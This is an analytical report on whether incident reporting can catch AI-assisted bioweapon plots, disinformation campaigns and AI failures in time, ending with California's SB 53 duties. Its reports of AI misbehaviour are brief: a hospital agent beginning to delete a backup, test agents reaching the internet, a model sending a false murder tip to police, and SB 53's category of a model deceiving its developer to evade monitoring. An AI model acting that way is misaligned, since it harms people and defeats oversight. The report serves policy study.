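*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three of the tasks that made up the main test.

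AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but nine successes are too few to rule one out. The data are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter as likely to succeed to 2.6 times as likely. There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range still included no benefit. Developers have released much more capable models since the trial, so it is better evidence about the summer of 2025 than about the present.

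The trial also gives a rough idea of how many attempts might fail. Across both groups, 144 people failed the main test and nine passed, or 16 failures for every success. If real plotters failed as often, there would be a good number of precursors to catch, which is the more hopeful case in the rate model. But a real plotter would have a harder task, and nobody would record their failures. People with AI also first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no better at requesting the right ones. AI might therefore lead novices to contact suppliers sooner, and that contact is one of the few chances for a stranger to notice something wrong.

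### Who holds the signals

An attempt might first show up in a conversation with a model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in general. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small number of cases go on to a fuller investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

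A single question about a pathogen usually reveals nothing about the user's intent. The pattern across an account is more informative, but only the developer can see it. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist inventing a murder or a scientist studying dangerous pathogens from someone planning a crime. He thinks a credible threat shows only in behaviour over several sessions.

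Orders for synthetic DNA can provide a different kind of signal. Biologists routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. Many of these companies, largely by choice, compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders, but in May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it. US guidance also asks companies to contact the FBI about orders they cannot explain. Screening has a major advantage over monitoring AI conversations because it works the same way whichever model the customer used, and even if they used none.

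Suppliers of laboratory equipment see purchases too, but thousands of schools and small companies buy similar things. Relatives, friends and colleagues may notice a change in somebody well before any company does. Doctors may see patients with an illness that is unusual for the place or season.

| Signal | Who holds it | Must they pass it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversation | The model's developer | Usually not; companies set their own thresholds |
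| Pattern across an account | The model's developer | Usually not |
| Order for synthetic DNA | The company that makes it | Mostly guidance rather than law |
| Purchase of equipment or materials | Suppliers | Only for some controlled items |
| Worry about a person's plans | Relatives, friends, colleagues | Rarely, though Britain requires it for terrorism |
| Unusual illness | Doctors and laboratories | Yes, for listed diseases |

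The duty to report is strongest when a doctor sees a sick patient, which is the last signal to appear. By then the attack has already happened, so a report can only limit the damage, and someone still has to recognise the cause. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food and made 751 people ill. Health officials investigated promptly but blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. The truth came out a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his followers.

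### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known group to have tried biological weapons, and several authorities had warning signs about it. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The group had also been trying to make biological weapons for years, but none of its biological attacks is known to have killed anyone.

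In the summer of 1993, people living near the group's building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, complained to the local authorities about a foul smell. The group refused to let officials inspect the building, so the officials examined the outside, found no obvious danger to health and did little more. Members admitted only after the subway attack that they had been spraying anthrax from the roof. Scientists eventually tested fluid that officials had collected in 1993 and found a strain too weak to cause disease.

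A year after Kameido, on 27 June 1994, the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto. Seven people died within days and hundreds were injured. Scientists identified the poison within a week, but the police focused on an innocent resident who had called for help and kept chemicals at home. That July, people living near the group's compound below Mount Fuji complained about a smell there too. Later that year, soil tests in the area found traces from making sarin, and a national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police planned to raid the group on 22 March. Its leaders expected a raid and attacked the subway two days earlier.

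At Kameido, people noticed a bad smell and reported it, but officials did not recognize the danger. It is hard to blame them much, since a bad smell is not normally a reason to test for anthrax. A central office that collected odd reports might have done no better in 1993, when it would have had only one such complaint among thousands of others. The second complaint was more significant because it came after the Matsumoto attack, when people knew that somebody in Japan could make sarin.

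By January 1995, the police already had evidence tying the group to sarin, and 78 days remained between the newspaper's report and the subway attack. But they were wary of investigating a registered religious body, and Japan did not ban the manufacture of sarin until after the attack. Better reporting would have helped most in the second half of 1994, when the police were still pursuing the wrong man.

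If the group had been using AI models, the models' developers might have had another piece of evidence. But they would have faced the same difficulty as the officials at Kameido, because a chemist's questions about a toxic substance are about as ordinary as a complaint about a smell.

### Finding ten people among a billion

One answer is to pass on everything suspicious and let the authorities sort it out. Suppose that an AI service has a billion users, ten of whom are planning a biological attack. A very good filter catches all ten and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the others:

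1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000

The filter correctly clears 99.99 per cent of innocent users, yet only about one in 10,000 of its flags points to a plotter. No police force could investigate everyone it flags, and none should want to. Just reading the flagged conversations, at 15 minutes each, would take about 14 people working full-time for a year.

Suppose trained reviewers read every flagged conversation, keep nine of the ten plotters on the list, and clear 99 per cent of the innocent users, or 99.9 per cent if they are more accurate.

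| | Innocent people on the list | Plotters on the list | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the filter | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| After a review that clears 99% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| After a review that clears 99.9% | 100 | 9 | 8% |

The better review leaves 109 people, few enough for specialists to investigate. About one in twelve of them is a plotter, but the review also wrongly rules out one plotter.

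Real reviewers would struggle to do as well, because they read the same words that set off the filter and will tend to make the same mistakes. A doctoral student working on a dangerous virus may look as alarming to a person as to the software. Independent information, such as whether the user works at a laboratory with a reason to ask, helps more. A second, unrelated signal would help most. If each of the hundred remaining innocent people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of having also placed a DNA order that the supplier couldn't explain, the chance that any of them had done so would be about 10 per cent. A plotter who had placed such an order would therefore stand out. But somebody would have to compare the customers of AI companies with those of DNA companies, and most of the people in that comparison would be working biologists.

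There may also be no plotters in a given year. The filter would still flag 100,000 people, and the company could not tell whether it had caught any plotters or flagged only scientists.

Published figures do not yet show how well this works. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the figure of over 200 referrals. The referrals cover violence of every kind. Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate without knowing how many conversations OpenAI flagged or how many referrals were justified. OpenAI's first regular report is due in early 2027.

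OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports of child abuse material to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its referrals for violence. American law requires those reports, software can match known images very accurately, and the images themselves are evidence of a crime. By contrast, questions about viruses are nearly always legal, and there is no list of questions that only a terrorist would ask.

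The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad definitions can produce so many reports that they hide the important ones. The forum represents the big developers, which would have to write the reports, but the arithmetic supports its warning when the reports are about individual users.

### What OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

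Rare cases get through both the filter and the review, and the company then has to decide whether to call the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and sibling, then five students and a staff member at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*'s anonymous sources, reports that the suspect had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 and told nobody. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a Canadian radio station the activity had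 not indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company added that an unannounced police visit can be distressing, and that referrals raise privacy concerns.

OpenAI noticed the danger in good time, so the whole delay came afterwards. The ban may also have left OpenAI with less information about the attacker. A company that bans someone without telling anyone else can no longer monitor that person itself, and leaves everyone else unaware of the danger. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect’s ChatGPT use*, reports that the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI did not find until the police had released her name.

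It is harder to say whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that the police already knew of the shooter's mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, then returned them. An opinion column, Diario Las Américas' *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, adds that the police had never held the main weapons used in the attack. A report from OpenAI would also have told them that she had recently shown a detailed interest in shooting people. They might have visited her and found the guns, or they might have filed the report without acting on it.

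OpenAI has since changed its threshold. According to the same column, it told the Canadian government that it would report the account under its current rules. Its community safety page now describes the criteria as flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. The courts are considering whether it had a duty to act in 2025. British Columbia sued in September 2026, claiming that the company's leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI has argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's credible threats, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

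Companies can report threats quickly when they decide to. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a threat that a user allegedly typed on 26 September 2026. Anthropic's reviewers passed it on, and prosecutors had filed a felony charge by 30 September. Fast reporting can also send police after threats that may not be serious. On 24 November, a South Korean man told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, and Korean police searched his flat on 2 December with a tactical unit on standby. They found nothing, and he said he had been joking, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. Anthropic has not explained which criteria it used.

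### Why "imminent" is the wrong test for biology

These users all wrote about violence directly. Someone preparing a biological weapon would not need to mention violence, and might spend months on work that looks like ordinary research. By the time an attack was imminent, the weapon would already exist. A rule that applies only when an attack is imminent is therefore better suited to a gunman, who can act within hours of deciding to, than to a slow project that is easiest to stop early.

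Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue for reporting some events before anyone is harmed. They set three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. They think that a model's help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons meets all three. A developer may see its model help a user but never learn what the user did next. Their precedent is the rule that a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

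They also tested their criteria on ten cases. The first criterion is whether AI helped cause the event. They excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and they excluded the Tumbler Ridge shooting because AI was a possible means of detecting it, not a cause. The criteria are meant to identify incidents that need an international response, so leaving out a shooting in one town is defensible. Leaving out the ricin case is more worrying, because when the police stop a plot early, they often don't yet know what the plotters used, and a rule that requires proof of AI's role will miss those cases.

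Reporting a model's failures avoids much of the trouble with reporting people. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write down, before release, why they believe a model poses no serious threat. They would then have 24 hours to tell a government agency about any event that weakens that reasoning. For example, if a developer had claimed that its safeguards stop the model from giving novices dangerous help in biology, and then found a conversation in which the model gave such help, it would have to report this even if the user was a curious student.

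This changes the base-rate problem a good deal. The student would be a false alarm in a search for possible terrorists, but is real evidence that the safeguard failed. The report doesn't need to name or accuse anyone, and innocent users help provide the warning. However, such a report would not catch a plotter already at work, and Ortega's threshold is low enough to produce many minor reports. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses and other early signals to voluntary sharing among companies and governments. That seems too weak for a serious failure of a biological safeguard, because the developer alone would decide whether to tell anyone else.

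### Models that nobody can watch

This only works if the developer can see the conversation. When an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, the developer can't monitor conversations to flag them and has no account to ban.

The specialised AI tools that biologists use are even more open. According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift*, 23 per cent of the best-performing ones have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those are fully open source. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. Most of these tools have been of little use to beginners, but conversational interfaces are making them easier to operate. They are also valuable for developing drugs and preparing for pandemics, so restricting them would hinder that work.

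Open models also make the signals from hosted ones harder to interpret. A careful plotter has reason to prefer a model that nobody is monitoring, so if a developer tightened its monitoring and then saw fewer suspicious conversations, the danger might have fallen or might only have moved to open models. As open models improve, they will make permanently available whatever help hosted models could give a year or two earlier.

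The remaining signals are outside the computer: DNA orders, purchases, worried relatives and unusual illness. DNA screening is the most promising because it comes before the harm and involves few companies, which already know how to do it. Making it compulsory would protect against users of every model, including models whose developers can't see how they are used. For this danger, it is a better use of resources than refining chat filters further.

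### Privacy and dangerous reports

More reporting about individuals can also harm people. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted in The Straits Times, warned against letting AI companies become "deputised as a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told TechCentral.ie that biased monitoring tools could flag members of minority groups more often. She also noted that therapists are trained to assess threats and must meet strict legal standards, while AI companies lack that expertise and accountability. People who fear being reported may stop confiding in chatbots, including those whom a chatbot would have talked out of doing harm.

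However, violent people do use these systems. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, an aggregated news report, says that a British public inquiry heard of more than 30 cases in which AI helped people plan mass-casualty attacks. Its examples involve bombs and a stabbing, but no biological weapons. In biology, scientists are the people most likely to suffer from false alarms, and the authorities would need their help in a real emergency.

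A reasonable compromise is a low threshold for a specialist's review and a much higher one for giving a user's name to the police. The specialist should know enough biology to recognise ordinary research. TechCentral.ie mentions proposals for independent bodies that would assess threats without revealing the user's identity. This would at least take the first decision away from a company worried about its reputation. Users should also know in advance when a company will read or pass on what they write.

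The content of a report can also be dangerous. A full account of a failed safeguard would include the question that got past it and the model's answer, which might be the information the safeguard was meant to withhold. Circulating every lesson as widely as possible, as aviation does, would be a mistake here. The developer could publish the date, the general type of failure, the number of accounts affected and whether it had fixed the fault, and share the details only with a few specialists who have secure systems.

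Too much secrecy would make the reports useless. The Lion Air captain's log entry left out the one fact that mattered. Similarly, another developer would learn almost nothing about where to look in its own model from a notice that "a biological safeguard failed". Someone at each company needs enough detail to run the same test. Everyone else must take the developer's word that the repair worked, unless the specialists who have the details also have the authority to check the repair.

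## Can reporting expose a disinformation campaign in time?

A disinformation campaign is an organised attempt to mislead the public, usually by people who hide their identities. AI companies call these campaigns "influence operations". The operators have to publish their material, but readers see one item at a time, and a single item may be lawful, ordinary and even true.

For example, some accounts on the social network X complained that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traced the posts to people in China who were posing as Americans and probably worked for a technology company with provincial governments as clients. Many real Americans hold the same opinion, so a reader who saw one of these posts would have had nothing to report. Only someone who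 could see many of the accounts together could have detected the deception.

The harm is also hard to identify because each reader's opinion may shift only slightly, nobody loses enough to complain, and the harm can't be traced to a single moment. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions" and argue that rules built around single events miss them. They suggest assessing incidents with a common cause together, as EU rules already require financial firms to do with related computer failures. For harms that never stop, they would issue an alert when the rate or severity changes abnormally, much as banks monitor their fraud losses. This could work for known campaigns, but nobody knows what number of undiscovered campaigns is normal.

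### How AI companies find campaigns

An AI company can sometimes see a campaign before the public does, because the operators use its model to plan, choose targets and write. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Social media companies usually see a campaign only once its posts are circulating. Anthropic, however, can't follow the material once operators take it elsewhere, so it relies on public sources and other companies to learn what happened next.

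Investigators look for details that unrelated users would be unlikely to have in common. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but the software kept requesting the same batch of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions of pictures. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms, but the sites shared hosting that led back to one operator. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

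Some operators give themselves away. In three Iranian cases, they hid their location with VPNs but then told Claude which state institutions they worked for. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT to keep a diary of a campaign against dissidents abroad. The campaign appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI matched some entries to real events, including false rumours in 2023 that a dissident had died.

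Other discoveries begin with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

As with other misuse, companies probably catch mainly the careless operators. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally, which developers can't monitor. Blocking one model may also achieve little. ChatGPT refused the Chinese official's request to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's incoming prime minister, but according to Lyngaas, hashtags attacking her still appeared on a Japanese artists' forum in late October.

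### How far a campaign spreads

Both companies grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo is now a principal investigator at OpenAI. The scale measures how far a campaign travels beyond the accounts that started it:

1. It stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without catching on.
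3. It appears on several platforms and real users spread it there.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people take it up.
6. It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The highest-rated campaign OpenAI has disrupted is Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America. It is one of two described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that operators posing as education officials in Lima, Peru, emailed schools and told them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. According to the operators' reports, some schools complied and sent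 back photographs.

At that stage, the campaign would have ranked near the bottom of the scale, because it consisted of private emails. The operators then claimed to have placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media, and OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared, which is enough for Category Four. One article prompted a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament, which raises the campaign to Category Five. OpenAI also rated the whole operation Category Five.

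The line between Five and Six is a matter of judgement. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a fake recording of a water company official saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. OpenAI thinks the recording prompted the government's official denial. The denial was a government action, but it corrected the lie, so Five seems right. If the government had changed its plans because of the recording, the rating should have been Six.

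Ratings also depend on evidence that operators have reason to inflate. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, Dark Clark's operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for. OpenAI (2025) originally put another operation, Stop News, in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

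### How long campaigns run before anyone reports them

Threat reports rarely give the day a company noticed a campaign or banned its accounts, but outsiders can at least compare the earliest known date of activity with the date of the report.

The table below includes four campaigns not yet described. The International Burke Institute claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that people in Russia were using ChatGPT to promote it, and that 34 of 36 sampled articles on its website were copied from elsewhere. The institute rejects the claims, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). In Malaysia, a platform that Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company ran about 1,000 fake accounts and profiled voters by constituency. An Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and placed nearly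 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. A second Chinese campaign, which OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs", posted cartoons attacking American trade policy.

| Campaign | Earliest known date | Public report | Time between | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's fake newsrooms | Mid-2025 | September 2026 | Over a year | Two |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Late 2025 | June 2026 | 5–8 months | One |
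| International Burke Institute | February 2025 | 25 August 2026 | 18 months | Low Three |
| Malaysian election platform | 10 May 2026 | September 2026 | About 4 months | Two |
| Bogus Bylines | July 2025 | 8 October 2026 | 14–15 months | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| Dark Clark | March 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 6–7 months | Five |

These intervals can understate or overstate how long a campaign went undetected. A campaign may have started before the earliest published date, and a company may ban accounts and warn other companies months before it tells the public. The Burke Institute's 18 months start when its website was registered, but the articles in OpenAI's sample appeared there only from September 2025. OpenAI was examining the site by 17 July 2026, 39 days before its report.

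Elections are unusual because the deadline for exposing a disinformation campaign is known in advance. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles and amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted from December onwards, so it acted at least 64 days after the vote. It did better in Kenya, where it found an operator preparing fake grassroots posts for an election in 2027.

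### Two cases that AI companies did not report

Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted about 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. They used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments and attracts people who like to scrutinise arguments, so the accounts should have been easier to catch there than on most forums. But the moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 only because the researchers told them. Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts, but the experiment ran to its end.

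Leaked documents examined by researchers at Vanderbilt University brought the Chinese company GoLaxy to public attention in August 2025. The documents described a system for producing tailored propaganda, its use in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the allegations. The profiles do not show that a campaign in the United States had begun, so the leak may have been an early warning, but nobody can rely on leaks to expose a campaign in time.

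Neither case shows how often outsiders miss a campaign, since the public learned of both only because somebody revealed them. Similar projects may have ended without anyone writing to the moderators.

### Why a small audience may still matter

Most of the campaigns that Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement, but the Breakout Scale doesn't measure how much each contact changes a person's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, measured this in four experiments with 6,923 people.

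In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control chat, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

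The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their opinions, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI also no longer had a detectable advantage in raising donations. A lasting change of 1.9 points is small, but a campaign in the last week before an election needs its effect to last only a few days, and the follow-up came too late to measure whether it would.

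Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. They paid participants, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas most of the campaigns in the threat reports relied on posts and articles. However, Anthropic found one operation that copied a real activist's account and used the copy to hold live conversations with his contacts in Iran. A campaign like that could persuade people while scoring very low on the Breakout Scale.

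The study also found that AI's advantage came largely from how much information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An operator who slows an AI down so that it passes for a person would therefore lose the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but could still run thousands of conversations at once.

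### An espionage campaign caught in progress

Monitoring accounts can also catch other kinds of misuse while it is happening. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the group targeted government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a small number of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it detected the campaign.

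The warning came too late to prevent the first break-ins, but it gave the victims a chance to limit the damage. Warning victims works better for hacking than for disinformation, because each victim of hacking is an identifiable organisation that can change its passwords and check what the hackers took. No company can notify everyone who has read a misleading post, and knowing about the deception may not undo its effect.

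### Who can see the warning signs

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that such activity is rarely limited to one platform. The evidence is therefore scattered, often among people who don't see it as their job to watch for disinformation.

| Signal | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Several users send a model the same detailed instructions, or one user requests many false identities | The model's developer |
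| New accounts post the same material within minutes | Social media companies, and researchers if the posts are public |
| Dozens of news sites appear together on shared servers | Hosting companies and researchers |
| An article carries the name of someone who did not write it | The person named and the original publisher |
| A freelance journalist has no history that anyone can check | Editors |
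| An official sends unexpected political instructions | The recipients and the office that the sender claims to represent |
| A stranger sends long, instant replies about politics | The person receiving them |
| A client orders fake accounts or slanted news | Staff at advertising and technology firms |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Genuine campaigners share slogans, and ordinary publishers run several sites from one server. False authorship is harder to explain innocently. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that the Burke Institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Any of them could have reported the false listing after searching for their own name.

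People inside a campaign may not know who they are working for. Dark Clark ran a research centre that hired Latin American researchers, paid their salaries and published more than 60 articles. OpenAI believes the researchers did not know they were working for Russians.

A rise in the share of known campaigns that reach Category Four or above would suggest that operators are becoming more effective, though better investigation could also raise that share by uncovering more of the serious campaigns. Dark Clark was the first Category Five campaign in about two and a half years of OpenAI reports, but one case does not establish a trend.

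### Have reports stopped campaigns?

The best evidence that reporting can expose a campaign in time comes from the French agency's fake newsrooms. Anthropic says it disrupted the network before the sites could build a real audience, although by then they had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The Malaysian platform did not reach a real audience either, as far as Anthropic could tell. But many influence operations fail without anyone intervening, so low reach doesn't prove that a ban worked. X had already suspended some accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" independently of OpenAI's findings.

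A campaign can also continue after its accounts are banned. The Bangladeshi operator had a program that scheduled YouTube videos well in advance, and closing the Claude accounts would not have removed those videos. Anthropic expects the operator to try to open new accounts. OpenAI (2025) found that an operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier disruption.

So far, the public reports have mainly documented campaigns. The accompanying bans have taken away one of the operators' tools and may have stopped a few campaigns early. The two operations that OpenAI exposed in October had already reached newspapers, and one had drawn in politicians. Earlier reports to the right people might have limited both. If the first editors to publish work by Bogus Bylines' invented journalists had learned that the names were false and warned other outlets, those outlets could have rejected many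 of the later articles.

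## What must developers report by law, and would a near miss qualify?

By the end of 2026, California and the European Union required developers of frontier models to report certain incidents, and New York was about to do the same. Most of these duties apply only after serious harm. California requires developers to report a near miss only if a model has deceived them in a particular way, and EU rules barely cover near misses. The American government asks for near-miss reports in only one document, and compliance is voluntary.

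### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, they must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

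1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

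Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

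The first three kinds require actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to tell the state. The part of the law that protects employees who raise concerns uses a wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that damage property, but that definition doesn't apply to the developer's duty to report.

The law would therefore give little early warning of a biological attack. A developer that found its model had given a novice expert-level help with a pathogen would not have to report it unless the harm followed. Disinformation is not on the list of catastrophic risks, so none of the campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in 2026 would qualify. For misaligned agents, only the fourth kind of incident could require a report before anyone is hurt. The hospital agent that began to delete a backup by mistake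 deceived nobody, so its developer would not have to report the mistake. Even if the agent had destroyed the records, California would probably require a report only if a patient was harmed as a result.

### What California learns and whom it can tell

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and need to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

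The public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. This is a weakness, because outsiders were the first to notice several of the 2026 incidents.

Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and nine more to tell the police. If SB 53 had covered the event, Anthropic would have met the deadline six days early. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that includes how they identify critical safety incidents, but the law sets no standard for how quickly they should find one.

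The reporting rules also don't require a developer to tell the victim. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law has no similar provision for warning other developers. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but that penalty does not apply to them.

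SB 53 also requires a second kind of report, which doesn't depend on harm. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California could have learned this way about the agents that reached the internet from OpenAI's tests in May, if OpenAI had included them in such an assessment. However, Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, point out that a company has a reason to skip or weaken its assessments if they create reporting duties and the law sets no minimum standard.

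Even a frank summary might not reach many people. The office must restrict access to staff who specifically need to see it, and the provision that lets California share incident reports with the federal government doesn't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena think such restrictions are a mistake, because the federal government is better placed to deal with threats to national security.

From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report containing anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train frontier models that a detailed description of an incident could identify the company responsible. The first report may also leave out most of what went wrong in 2026, because the office has so far interpreted the definition narrowly.

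### New York and Illinois

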